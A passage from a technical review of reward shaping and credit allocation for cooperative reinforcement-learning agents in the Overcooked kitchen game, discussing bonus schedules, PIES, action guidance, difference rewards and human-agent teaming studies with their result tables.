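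In Cramped Room, the bonuses end while the agent still plays 80% of its games with a copy of itself, so it does most of its learning about the clone while being rewarded only for soups. In Counter Circuit, the bonuses last until the switch from copy to clone is complete. Comparing the kitchens therefore mixes the effect of the layout with the effect of the schedule. The agents that played with people in the user study had slightly different settings, because Carroll and colleagues improved the settings afterward and did not repeat the study.

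They also trained groups of three agents with population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst agent with an altered copy of the best. For these agents, the tables also give total training time. The bonuses ended after 3 million of 8 million steps in Cramped Room but after 7 million of 8 million in Forced Coordination, where agents had only the last eighth of training to adjust to the task reward alone.

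Later work often fades out the bonuses over the first half of training. Gessler and colleagues did so over 5 of 10 million steps, and *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) did so over 15 of 30 million. In the 2026 benchmark, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises over the first 5% of training and then falls along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, about 80% of the learning rate, summed over the run, falls in the first half, while the agents still receive bonuses. An agent with a bad habit at the halfway point has to correct it with ever smaller updates.

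The schedule also affects the partners that this benchmark supplies for testing other agents. To get a range of skill, the benchmark saves five copies of some partners at even intervals during training. If the first two copies date from 6 and 12 million steps, the bonus weights were 0.6 and 0.2 when they were saved. Some of the less skilled partners may therefore still collect bonuses, which is not how an inexperienced person plays.

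### Keeping the advice separate from the task

With a fading reward, the critic has to predict a mixture of task points and bonuses that changes all the time. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, avoid this with a method called policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent keeps two sets of estimates:

1. Q(s, a) estimates the future task reward after action a in state s. It learns from the task reward alone.
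2. A(s, a) estimates the future advice points, such as one point for every move that an adviser recommends.
3. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a), apart from occasional random moves.
4. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero.

(Behboudian and colleagues store A with a minus sign and subtract it, which is equivalent.) Once ξ is zero, the agent chooses by its estimates of the task reward, which contain no advice points to remove. The advice still affects the agent, because it determined which situations the agent had seen and so which estimates are accurate.

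They designed PIES after finding the fault in the 2015 conversion method mentioned earlier. That method learns a potential Φ(s, a) equal to the future advice points with a minus sign. When the learning has settled,

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′),

so the shaped reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) is exactly the advice. The agent seems to get its advice in a form that cannot change the best policy.

The fault lies in the term left over when the potentials cancel. From time t onwards, the shaped rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), so the agent's estimate for each action is Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a), the task reward plus the expected advice. Because the leftover term differs between actions, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate maximises task reward and advice together, as if it had received the advice as a plain bonus. The method's inventors had argued that no correction was needed if the potential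 started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues point out that the correction depends on the current potential, which stops being zero as soon as the agent learns anything from the advice.

The demonstration used a grid of four squares. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, and bad advice gave it 1 point for each move away. The discount was 0.3, so future points counted for little, but an agent next to the goal could still get about 1.10 points by stepping away and back forever, compared with 1 point for entering the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even with more random exploration. Adding the current potential back to the estimates fixed this, but the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice, even when the advice was good. The potential keeps growing as the agent learns, so the correction takes away more than the earlier shaped rewards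 gave.

PIES found the shortest route with bad advice and learned faster with good advice, on this grid and in two larger tasks. But the comparison somewhat favored PIES, because Behboudian and colleagues tried four fading speeds and reported the best one for each kind of advice. For bad advice it was C = 5, the fastest, which removes the advice after five episodes. For good advice it was C = 50, the slowest. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance.

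Forbes and colleagues later tested a simpler version of PIES in Montezuma's Revenge. They multiplied the bonus for unfamiliar screens by a weight that reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the weight approached zero and never recovered. The useful behaviour depended on the bonus, and the task reward was too rare to sustain it. The best version of the researchers' own method kept the bonus and phased in its correction, which reached full strength only once the agent had better value estimates.

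### Borrowing actions from a helper

The agent that will do the task doesn't have to receive shaped rewards. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained two policies, a main agent that learned only from the task reward and a helper that learned from shaped rewards. At each step, the helper chose the action with probability ε, and the main agent chose it otherwise. Both policies then learned from the same games, each with its own rewards.

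At the start, ε was 0.95, so the helper played nearly all the time and the main agent learned from successes it could not yet have produced. After a set period, ε fell linearly. Because the main agent was learning from actions that another policy had chosen, the program weighted each action by the ratio of the main agent's probability of choosing it to that of the policy that chose it. It limited these ratios as PPO does.

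Huang and Ontañón tested the method in μRTS, a small strategy game in which players gather resources, build and fight. They ran ten training runs per condition on three tasks. The scores below are the number of attacks, the number of combat units produced, and the match result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Scores in parentheses come from a variant that skips updates when a batch contains no reward.

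| Training | Attacks | Combat units | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.30 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | −0.07 (−0.05) |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Helper fades out by 1.8 million steps | 11.00 (11.00) | 2.95 (9.48) | −0.06 (−0.05) |
| Helper fades out by 9 million steps | 11.00 (11.00) | 8.31 (6.96) | 0.11 (0.52) |
| Helper keeps half of the choices | 11.00 (10.67) | 9.67 (9.36) | 0.40 (0.30) |

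In the match, agents whose helper faded out quickly did no better than agents with the task reward alone. Agents that had the helper for longer did better, but their results varied a lot between runs. The figure of 0.52 comes from the best of six guided versions.

In the combat-unit task, the shaped reward gave a point for each resource gathered and returned, and agents trained on it gathered everything before producing any combat units. Main agents with a long fade copied this slower approach. With the short fade and the skipped updates, they learned to gather and produce at the same time. In a typical game, such an agent had three units by time 890, compared with 1,410 for an agent trained on the shaped reward. Their scores were nearly equal, at 9.48 against 9.57, because the score counts units and ignores when they appear. The main agent still had an incentive to produce units early, because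 discounting makes an early unit worth more than a late one.

These results are from 2020 and a small game, and the method has not replaced the simple schedule in cooking games. Using it there would also create a problem if the main agent's training partner adapts, because the partner would see the helper's moves for most of early training and adapt to the helper instead of the main agent.

### Training cooks on soups alone

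The comparison mentioned in the previous section tested HSP and MEP with their usual fading bonuses and without any. It was part of the evaluation of CooT, a method that adapts to a partner by using a record of their recent games. After training, the agents played 50 games with each of 10 unfamiliar artificial partners in each kitchen, or 15 in the kitchen with several recipes. The scores are averages over three training runs.

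| Kitchen | MEP, shaped | MEP, sparse only | HSP, shaped | HSP, sparse only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 127.4 | 133.5 | 134.0 | 130.9 |
| Bothway Coordination | 22.8 | 13.1 | 55.0 | 41.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 40.3 | 4.6 | 41.1 | 10.2 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 16.6 | 5.6 | 29.4 | −1.9 |
| Counter Circuit | 1.9 | 2.4 | 21.4 | 8.3 |

In Asymmetric Advantages, removing the bonuses made almost no difference. Across the other four kitchens, the average fell by 69% for MEP and 60% for HSP. Results without bonuses also varied widely. HSP's mean of 41.8 in Bothway Coordination has a standard deviation of 37.0 across three runs, so some runs must have learned far more than others, as we would expect if learning depends on a lucky first delivery.

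The good scores in Asymmetric Advantages seem to conflict with the average of 0.0 that Urgun and Gungor's agents got there without bonuses. But those agents trained for only about 400,000 steps, with partners who were also beginners. A partner who already makes soup can supply the first successes for an agent to learn from. Such a partner can also raise the agent's test score by scoring alone in this kitchen, so the return of 133.5 doesn't show how much of the work the agent did.

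In Counter Circuit, MEP scored about 2 points per game with or without shaping. Bonuses for onions and dishes can help an agent learn to make soup, but they don't teach it to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner. Wherever the bonuses made a difference, they helped, so their guidance outweighed any bad habits they caused. A different schedule might still have worked better than the one tested.

CooT scored higher on average than all of these versions without any shaped reward. But it learned by imitating 36 policies that others had trained to play well with HSP's partners, and those partners had their own rewards and penalties for events. CooT, like the main agent in action guidance, could do without bonuses partly because it copied agents whose training had involved them.

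Shcherbinin and colleagues also report that plain PPO could not learn Forced Coordination within a million steps when their version of Overcooked rewarded only delivered soup. They then added half of each shaped reward, but the median final score over 25 runs was zero. Only four runs of plain PPO reached an average of 3 points or more, and the best averaged 34.5.

A million steps is a short run for this kitchen. Carroll and colleagues kept some bonus for 2.5 million steps of self-play there, and Gessler and colleagues' agents, which averaged 199 points, trained for 10 million. The remark is therefore evidence about a small training budget and doesn't show that PPO could never learn the task from the reward for soups alone. Shcherbinin and colleagues also give no scores for the runs without shaping.

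### Too early or too late

Ending the bonuses too early risks getting no soup at all, while ending them too late usually still produces soup, but perhaps by a slow or awkward routine. The kitchen experiments provide much better evidence for the first danger than for the second. Several experiments without bonuses ended at or near zero, whereas the clearest case of a habit that lasted too long comes from the strategy game.

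Withdrawing the bonuses late could do more lasting damage if long training on them also made the network worse at learning. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers now attribute this loss less to early overfitting, the explanation behind primacy bias, and more to causes they can measure, such as neurons that no longer respond to any input and weights that have grown too large. A designer can check for both at the horizon. If the network has neither problem and the agent still fetches needless dishes, it more likely does so because it rarely tries anything else, and more exploration is a better remedy than resetting its weights.

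Training time is a poor guide to when to fade a shaped reward, because runs with the same settings learn at different speeds. Shcherbinin and colleagues note that a designer can instead use the task score to decide when to withdraw their correction. The same approach would suit bonuses. The program could keep the bonus at full weight until a pair delivers, say, five soups per game for several batches in a row, then fade it, and raise it again if deliveries stop. Hao and colleagues' adaptive weights also respond to the rewards, but their stage reward still fades on a fixed schedule.

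A trigger based on the team's score works for two beginners who learn together, but it fails when the partner can already cook, like the clone that made soup while Carroll and colleagues' agents did little. The team would reach the required score at once, and the agent would lose its bonuses before it had learned to do anything. With such a partner, the program has to count the agent's own contributions to each soup.

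## Which cook is paid for a joint step

When two cooks contribute to the same step, the designer must decide how to divide the bonus between them, a choice called *credit allocation*. The Overcooked simulator gives each event bonus to the cook that performs the event, so a cook earns 3 points for putting an onion into a pot even if its partner fetched the onion. Urgun and Gungor found that this rule can keep two agents from learning to cooperate at all. The revised version of their March 2026 paper covers two kitchens and the game Level-Based Foraging.

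### The supplier's share

In Forced Coordination, one agent is on the side with the onions and dishes, and the other is on the side with the pots. Urgun and Gungor call them the supplier and the cook. The cook earns at least 14 of the 17 shaped points for a correct soup, 9 for placing the onions and 5 for lifting out the soup. The supplier can earn at most the 3 points for taking a dish, and it earns no bonus for handing over onions.

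Both agents receive the 20 points for a delivery, so supplying onions is still the supplier's best policy if the cook knows how to use them. But this policy is hard to learn. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) explains that the supplier gets a learning signal only once the cook can use what it receives, and the cook can't learn to use onions and dishes until the supplier passes them, which rarely happens in random play.

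The first section's factor of about 0.94 per step for delayed credit gives a rough estimate of how much a share of the placement bonus helps. Suppose the supplier puts an onion on the counter, the cook drops it into a pot 10 steps later, and the supplier gets half of the bonus, or 1.5 points. If the critic still predicts zero, this adds about 0.81 to the advantage of passing the onion. A delivery 50 steps after the pass would add about 0.91, but if only one passed onion in a thousand ends up in a correct soup, the delivery reward adds just 0.0009 on average, which would be hard to distinguish from all the other variation.

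Very early versions of the game offered a different kind of shaping, based on the distance to pots or dispensers. This could have given both agents rewards, but the supplier's would have been for walking to the onions, not for passing them on.

### Soups with one onion

Urgun and Gungor trained five pairs of agents with the simulator's own bonuses and tested each pair in 30 games. The agents delivered 407 soups in those 150 games. None of the soups matched the order, and 386 contained a single onion.

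The 5-point bonus for lifting out a soup explains much of this. The newer simulator, where one onion is enough to start a pot, gives the bonus for any cooked soup, whether or not the soup can earn the delivery reward. A cook that receives three onions and cooks them one at a time earns 3 × (3 + 5) = 24 shaped points. If it cooks them together, it earns 9 + 5 = 14 shaped points, plus 20 for delivering the soup. The total of 34 is higher, but a cook that has never delivered a correct soup has received at most the 14 points for making one.

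A supplier that rarely provides onions makes the wrong recipe more tempting. A cook with one onion in the pot may wait a long time for the next, but starting the pot earns 5 points after about 20 steps. Delivering the wrong soup earns nothing, but it frees the cook's hands for the next pickup.

Like most wrong products, these soups come mainly from a failure of learning. The failure has two possible causes, the missing credit for the supplier and the unconditional pickup bonus, and Urgun and Gungor's experiments let us separate them.

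### The same points with a different recipient

To test the first cause, they compared the simulator's bonuses with their "manual reward", which has the same terms but splits each bonus between the two agents. The team's total for each event stays the same.

They then repeated the test with a reward program that a language model had repaired. This program paid 6 points for each useful onion placement, 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. If ℓᵢ marks a placement by agent i, agent i receives

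3ℓᵢ + 1.5(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂).

In the control condition, agent i receives 6ℓᵢ instead, so all 6 points go to the cook. Urgun and Gungor did not change the other terms, and they settled on the control rule before seeing any final results. The table gives the average task score per game.

| Reward program | Shared credit | Acting agent only | Drop, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's bonuses | 65.6 | 0.4 | 65.2 (40.9 to 91.6) |
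| Repaired reward | 68.1 | 0.4 | 67.7 (52.5 to 83.6) |

A score of 0.4 over 150 games amounts to three correct soups. The score fell in every paired run for both programs. With the repaired reward, useful onion placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per game. Only the supplier can provide onions in this kitchen, and without a share of the credit it had almost stopped providing them. Urgun and Gungor also replayed all 120,000 recorded steps from the final tests and confirmed that the two versions of the reward gave the team the same total for the same events.

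Intervals from resampling only five runs per condition tend to be too narrow, but the drop is so large and consistent that chance is an unlikely explanation. How long the failure would last is less certain. Urgun and Gungor trained agents for longer with several of the shared-credit rewards, but not with the versions that failed. Gessler and colleagues' agents, which learned this kitchen well, trained about 24 times as long. Since cooperation remains the best policy under either rule, agents might eventually discover it without shared credit.

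The result also depends on the learning program keeping a separate reward for each agent. If the agents share every bonus equally, each receives 20 points for a delivery and half of each bonus, which is the same as training on one team reward with a shaping weight of one half. If the program combines all rewards into a team total from the start, the total doesn't depend on which agent triggered each event, so changing who receives a bonus has no effect.

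No people took part in the test, and a person in the supplier's position would know that soup needs onions even without a bonus. The finding matters when training agents to work with people. For example, if an agent learns the supplier's job beside a fixed human model, the acting-agent rule gives most of the bonuses to the model, which doesn't learn from them.

### How the repair works

Urgun and Gungor begin the repair by measuring the reward itself. They take recorded situations from the kitchen and calculate how much reward a program would give for a particular event and for staying in place. The difference between these two rewards is the *gap*. A positive gap for lifting out a wrong soup means the program encourages the mistake. Other measurements show which agent gets credit for cooperative steps. A language model uses the results to rewrite the program, and new agents train from scratch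 with the revised version.

Selection depends only on the task score, so a program gains no advantage from giving larger bonuses. The language model gets two rounds with two candidates each. It can also run up to eight short trials, each a quarter as long as a full run. The candidates and trials together use no more training than six full runs.

The table follows the search in Forced Coordination. Each row comes from one training run with the same random seed.

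| Reward program | Gap for starting a wrong soup | Gap for lifting one out | Task score | Wrong soups delivered per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Round 1: penalties for both mistakes | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Round 1: shared credit for placements added | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Round 2: pickup gap corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
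| Round 2: gap corrected, supplier also credited at pickup | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

With penalties alone, the agents stopped delivering wrong soups but never delivered a correct one. The program discouraged both mistakes, but the supplier still gained nothing by passing onions until the first correct delivery. The other candidate in that round shared the credit for useful placements, and its score rose to 110.7 even though its pickup gap stayed slightly positive. It also changed the size of the penalties and added a small one for holding a dish too early, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the shared credit made the difference. The control experiment, which changed only the recipient, is much better evidence.

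The second round of changes added little. Moving the pickup gap from +0.01 to −0.01 left the score almost unchanged. Crediting the supplier when the cook lifts out a correct soup raised the score by 17 points, which is less than one soup per game, and a gain that small in a single run could be luck. Urgun and Gungor selected this last version. In other test situations, it gave 4 points for starting a correct soup and still gave 5 for lifting one out.

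They then froze the program and trained new agents with five unused seeds. The new agents averaged 87.2 points, compared with 128.7 in the development run. Some decline is normal when researchers choose a winner by its score on a particular run, because the winning score is usually partly due to luck. The five runs in the credit test used other seeds and averaged about 68 points.

### Two kitchens and a foraging game

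Urgun and Gungor compared the repair method with training agents on four other rewards: the task reward alone, the manual reward, a reward found by a method modeled on Eureka, and a reward from the same language model without the incentive measurements. In Eureka, an earlier method, a language model writes reward code and revises it after seeing training results. The scores are means over five runs, with standard deviations. The foraging score runs from 0 to 1.

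| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Level-Based Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.704 ± 0.316 |
| Manual | 65.6 ± 32.7 | 194.8 ± 113.0 | 0.664 ± 0.215 |
| Eureka pattern | 65.1 ± 15.4 | 345.3 ± 25.8 | 0.742 ± 0.330 |
| Language model without measurements | 37.3 ± 36.2 | 372.1 ± 33.2 | 0.747 ± 0.212 |
| Language model with measurements | 87.2 ± 27.4 | 380.4 ± 37.6 | 0.882 ± 0.069 |

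The repaired reward had the highest mean in every column, but in Forced Coordination much of the improvement didn't require a language model. Sharing the simulator's bonuses raised the score from 0.4 to 65.6. The repair added another 21.6 points, with a 95% interval from −8.8 to 50.3, so the experiment doesn't establish that it beat simple sharing. The repaired reward's average also differed by about that much between two sets of seeds.

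Correcting the recipe reduced wrong deliveries. Agents with the manual reward delivered 1.20 wrong soups per game, alongside about 3.3 correct ones, because the pickup bonus still applied to any soup. Agents with the repaired reward delivered only 0.17 wrong soups per game. The two causes of the original failure therefore had different effects. The lack of shared credit meant that the supplier barely took part, while the unconditional pickup bonus led even a working pair to waste more than a quarter of its deliveries.

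Training for twice as long narrowed the differences. The repaired reward reached 168.0 and the Eureka pattern 163.1. The language model without measurements averaged 101.9 because two of its five runs still produced almost nothing. The repaired reward had a clearer advantage over the Eureka pattern in the average score over the whole of training, 88.5 against 75.9, because its agents learned faster.

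That comparison is not quite even. In Forced Coordination, the Eureka search started from the manual reward, which already shared credit, while the other two searches started from the simulator's bonuses and had to find a way to share credit. Urgun and Gungor also ran each search only once, so the five runs measure how reliably agents learn from the chosen program, not how reliably the language model would find such a program again.

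In Asymmetric Advantages, all three searches began with shared credit, and both versions of the language-model agent nearly doubled the manual reward's score. The version without measurements also found reward terms for starting to cook correctly and incorrectly, so it fixed the recipe and scored almost as high as the version with them. The measurements mattered less when the language model could find the main fault by itself.

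The manual reward had a different fault in foraging, which may explain why it sped up only early learning there. It rewarded an agent for approaching the food nearest to it, even if this took the team away from the food that both agents needed to reach. Such moves earned 0.056 on average, compared with 0.031 for progress towards the common target. The repaired reward changed these averages to −0.010 and 0.086. Agents trained with it collected all the food in 75.3% of games, compared with 43.3% for the manual reward and 46.0% for the task reward alone.

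### What the team would have scored without one cook

The repaired reward's split of 4.5 and 1.5 points came out of a search. A *difference reward* gives a general rule instead, paying each agent according to how much worse the team would have done without it. In the notation that Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use, agent i receives

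Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where G(z) is the team's score and G(z₋ᵢ) is the score without agent i's contribution. The table applies this to three invented games between agents A and B.

| Game | Team score | Score without A | Score without B | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination: they make four soups | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Asymmetric Advantages: A makes six soups, B does nothing | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
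| Asymmetric Advantages: B blocks a pot with a wrong soup, and A makes only five | 100 | 0 | 120 | 100 | −20 |

In the first game, both agents are necessary, so each gets credit for all four soups. The rewards add up to 160 because the rule doesn't divide a fixed total. The same calculation for an onion bonus would give 3 points each to the supplier and the cook, instead of 0 and 3. In the other two games, a shared score would give B 120 points for doing nothing in one and 100 for getting in the way in the other.

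Wolpert and Tumer (2011) call this idea "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film, in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, first published in 2002. They proved that an agent can raise this reward only by raising the team's score. In their proof, the subtracted term leaves out everything the agent's action affects, so it stays the same whatever the agent does. Any change in the agent's reward must therefore equal the change in the team's score.

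Individual payments that merely add up to the team's total don't have this property. Wolpert and Tumer give an example with six drivers, each trying to minimise the cost of their own journey. On the original roads, they spread over two routes and each journey costs 83. After a new link road opens and the drivers settle into new routes, each journey costs 92. The individual costs add up to the total in both cases, but each driver ignores the delay their choice imposes on the others. In simulated data networks, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher when each router minimised the cost of its own traffic than when it learned from an approximate difference reward.

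Giving every agent the full team score would also align their interests, but subtracting the second term removes noise. If the contributions of n agents vary independently and by the same amount, the other agents account for (n − 1)/n of the variation in the score each agent receives. That share is 99% with a hundred agents and 50% with two, so two cooks have less to gain from difference rewards than a large team does.

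Devlin and colleagues tested this with 100 agents that each choose one of five sections of a beach. A section with x agents has a value of x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at seven agents. If a fourteenth agent joins a section, the value falls from about 2.03 to 1.89. That agent's selfish reward, the value of its own section, is 1.89, but its difference reward is −0.13. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, where a selfish agent would earn almost nothing and leave. Agents did worst with the selfish reward, better with the shared total, and best with difference rewards.

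The ranking changed in a second task, where four agents moved around a grid to observe points of interest. On a small grid, agents that each earned points for their own observations did as well as those with difference rewards, and on a larger grid they did better. Agents there seldom work against each other, so a simple individual reward does little harm. Individual bonuses may also be adequate in a kitchen where each cook can make soup alone, but Urgun and Gungor ran their credit test only in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can.

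Shared credit may also suit Forced Coordination unusually well. Every onion the cook places there must have come from the supplier, so the supplier's 1.5 points always follow useful work. In Counter Circuit, an idle partner would get 1.5 points for each onion the other cook fetched and placed alone. Those points wouldn't make idling better than working, but they would add noise to what the partner learns.

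### Applying difference rewards in a kitchen

A difference reward doesn't help untrained agents if the designer applies it only to soup deliveries. Before the first delivery, the team scores zero with or without the supplier, so the difference is also zero. Devlin and colleagues note that the method works best when the original reward changes gradually. In Overcooked, the designer would need to apply the difference reward to the event bonuses as well. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes delayed rewards from the problem of crediting each agent. A potential that changes during training can shorten the wait for a reward, while a difference reward separates the agents' contributions.

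The designer also has to define what "without the agent" means. Wolpert and Tumer erase the agent's contribution from the record without working out what the others would have done instead. In Counter Circuit, this gives a partner that passes an onion full credit for the onion's placement, although the cook could have carried it around the counter. Simulating the game without the partner would credit the partner only with the time it saved, but that requires predicting how the cook would have behaved alone.

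Games with many steps pose a further difficulty. Wolpert and Tumer's proof requires the designer to remove everything the agent's action affects, including later effects on its partner. If the designer removes only the agent's own part at each step, some of those effects remain in the subtracted term, and the agent can gain by changing them. Devlin and colleagues therefore warn that difference rewards must alter the equilibria of some games.

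Difference rewards can be combined with potential-based shaping in two ways. The first uses the team's score without the agent as a potential, Φ(s) = G(s₋ᵢ), which preserves the equilibria and needs no hand-written advice. When each beach game lasted five steps, this did better than the shared score alone or with a hand-written potential. The second adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward. It learned up to 23.8 times as fast as difference rewards alone and scored 196% more on the large grid. However, it preserves only the equilibria of the game with difference rewards. *MARS-RA* is similar to the first approach, putting its estimates of what agents contribute into a potential because those estimates change during training.

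The research group LIRA reports in *Our paper on ad hoc teaming was accepted to AAMAS 2026!* (2025) that difference rewards, combined with a method called generalized policy improvement, improved coordination with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked and other environments. The agent has a library of policies from earlier training and chooses its actions by comparing the policies' estimated values. With the team reward, a policy that was once paired with an excellent partner may look better than it is. The researchers therefore estimate the values from the agent's difference rewards, which put more weight on what the agent itself contributed.

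## How agents trained with shaped rewards work beside people

Most of the results so far come from agents that played with other agents. Carroll and colleagues ran the first test with people in this kitchen in 2019. In that test and many later studies, a person plays short games with a trained agent, and the researchers count the soups.

### Sixty people and three kinds of partner

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played a 400-step game in each of the five kitchens, always with the same type of agent. One type had trained by self-play, another through population-based training in a small group of agents, and the third with the clone of human play.

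The clone-trained agent did best overall. Its teams outscored those of the other two agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the two in the rest. In some cases they beat pairs of people. An analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with variation within them, gave F(2,224) = 6.49. If the agents were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about two of every thousand studies.

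That probability is too low. The 224 is the number of independent observations left for measuring the variation within groups, which is more than 60 people can provide, so the test must have treated every game as a separate observation. But one person's five games are related, because a skilled player raises the score in all five, and all five count for the same agent.

Carroll and colleagues also left out 41 of the roughly 300 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out where it would fail. The exclusions were spread fairly evenly across the three agents (11 for self-play and 15 for each of the others), so they probably didn't favour any one agent much. When the uncooperative games were included, the clone-trained agent was still clearly ahead of the population-trained one, but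 its lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The overall result was also weaker, with F(2,250) = 4.10. The paper reports p < 0.01 for this, but the correct value is about 0.018.

### Waiting at one pot, walking in one direction

Carroll and colleagues describe several ways the agents failed and call their explanations speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one.

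In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. When a person came the other way, the agents kept walking into them until the person gave way. In Cramped Room, the agents kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when a person stood in the corner it passed through.

The clone-trained agent was more flexible. It used both pots, and when it carried onions round the ring it tended to adapt to the direction the person had chosen. But on one side of Asymmetric Advantages, it failed by leaving the hard work to its partner. Carroll and colleagues think it had trained badly for that side and had come to rely on the clone.

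People made up for some of these faults. After a few collisions in Cramped Room, they learned to keep out of the corner. The clone never adapts in this way, which may be why the agents differed less from one another when working with people than in simulation.

### The same bonuses for all three agents

All three agents trained with fading bonuses and differed mainly in their training partners. The study is therefore evidence about training with the wrong partner, and it does not show that shaped rewards harmed teamwork.

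Cramped Room was the only kitchen where, in the published settings, the clone-trained agent's bonuses faded out earlier than the self-play agent's. The clone-trained agent did better with people both there and in Coordination Ring, where its bonuses lasted longer than the self-play agent's. These results give no sign that longer-lasting bonuses made an agent a worse partner, but a comparison across a few kitchens, with so much else changing, could easily miss such an effect.

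The failures also look more like arbitrary conventions than habits learned from bonuses. A cook earns the same bonus for putting an onion in either pot, nothing extra for walking clockwise, and no further bonus between lifting out a soup and reaching the serving counter.

A more recent result supports this reading. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained self-play agents in the same way but with different random seeds, across many generated kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that such variety might force agents to learn more general habits. It did help agents in unfamiliar kitchens, but among agents holding an onion in one corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Every training run has the same bonus, so a habit caused by the bonus should appear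 in much the same form in most runs. A preference that changes with the random seed must therefore have some other source.

Agents that trained directly with the clone let it make the soup even though they received event bonuses, so the bonuses evidently weren't enough to teach them to cook. Bonuses should discourage idleness if an agent receives them only for its own steps, because an idle agent would then collect none.

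### What a team score leaves out

Suppose a person delivers four soups while the agent stands in a corner. The team scores 80 points, the same as if the two had shared the work. The sparse reward depends only on deliveries, so it doesn't show whether the agent helped, did nothing, or got in the way and made the person work around it.

One remedy is to compare the team with a person working alone. Carroll and colleagues discarded recordings of human pairs who scored less than about what one person could manage, so their cut-offs can serve as a rough baseline. Those games lasted about 1,200 steps, so dividing the cut-offs by three gives an estimate for 400 steps. The table compares these estimates with results from *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), which tested two agents, HiPT and IAD, with 24 people. Both agents switch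 between several learned styles of play. The comparison assumes that the agents' games with people lasted 400 steps, as their training games did.

| Kitchen | One person alone, estimated | Person with HiPT | Person with IAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 73 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 93 | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 50 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 60 | 40 | 63 |

Ahmad and colleagues report that IAD beat HiPT in every layout. But in Counter Circuit, a person with IAD scored only about as much as a person might have alone, and a person with HiPT scored a third less. The solo score is a rough estimate based on different players, so small differences mean little. Still, scoring higher with one agent than with another doesn't show that people do better with that agent than alone.

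Another remedy is to record who does what. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments in a web browser, counts deliveries separately for people and agents. People tended to take over deliveries and leave the onions to the agent, with no visible change in the team's score. The score doesn't show whether this was a sensible division of labour or a sign that people didn't trust the agent with the last step.

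### Counting what one player does for the other

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, went further and measured how much partners rely on each other's actions. They describe the kitchen as a list of facts, such as "there is an onion on the middle counter". Every action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must be true before a player can take it, and it adds new facts, add(a). An *interdependence* is a pair of actions in which player j's earlier action supplies what player i's later action needs:

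add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ).

If one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the two actions form such a pair.

A pair counts as *constructive* only if it meets two conditions. First, the object must end up contributing to the goal, so an onion that never reaches a delivered soup doesn't count. Second, the giver can't get the object back unchanged, and the receiver can't take an object it has already held in the same state. These conditions prevent two players from raising the count by passing a dish back and forth.

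Biswas and colleagues also counted the person's actions that the agent could have built on, such as putting an onion within reach, and calculated the share that it never built on. These actions can be called offers, although a person may put an onion down just to free a hand.

The study tested four similar agents, MEP, HSP, COLE and FCP, all trained mainly to maximise the task reward. The 36 participants, five of them in a pilot study, were students aged 18 to 31, and 23 had never played the game. They played in Counter Circuit, where passing items over the counter is optional, and in Forced Coordination, where it is necessary.

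### Ignored onions

The table shows the average results with people. The passes per soup are calculated from the published averages, at 20 points per soup.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive passes per soup | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive passes per soup | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 0.5 | 70% | 56.9 | 4.0 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.4 | 82% | 44.1 | 3.9 | 40% |
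| HSP | 41.1 | 0.7 | 81% | 60.6 | 4.0 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.9 | 98% | 35.3 | 4.0 | 37% |

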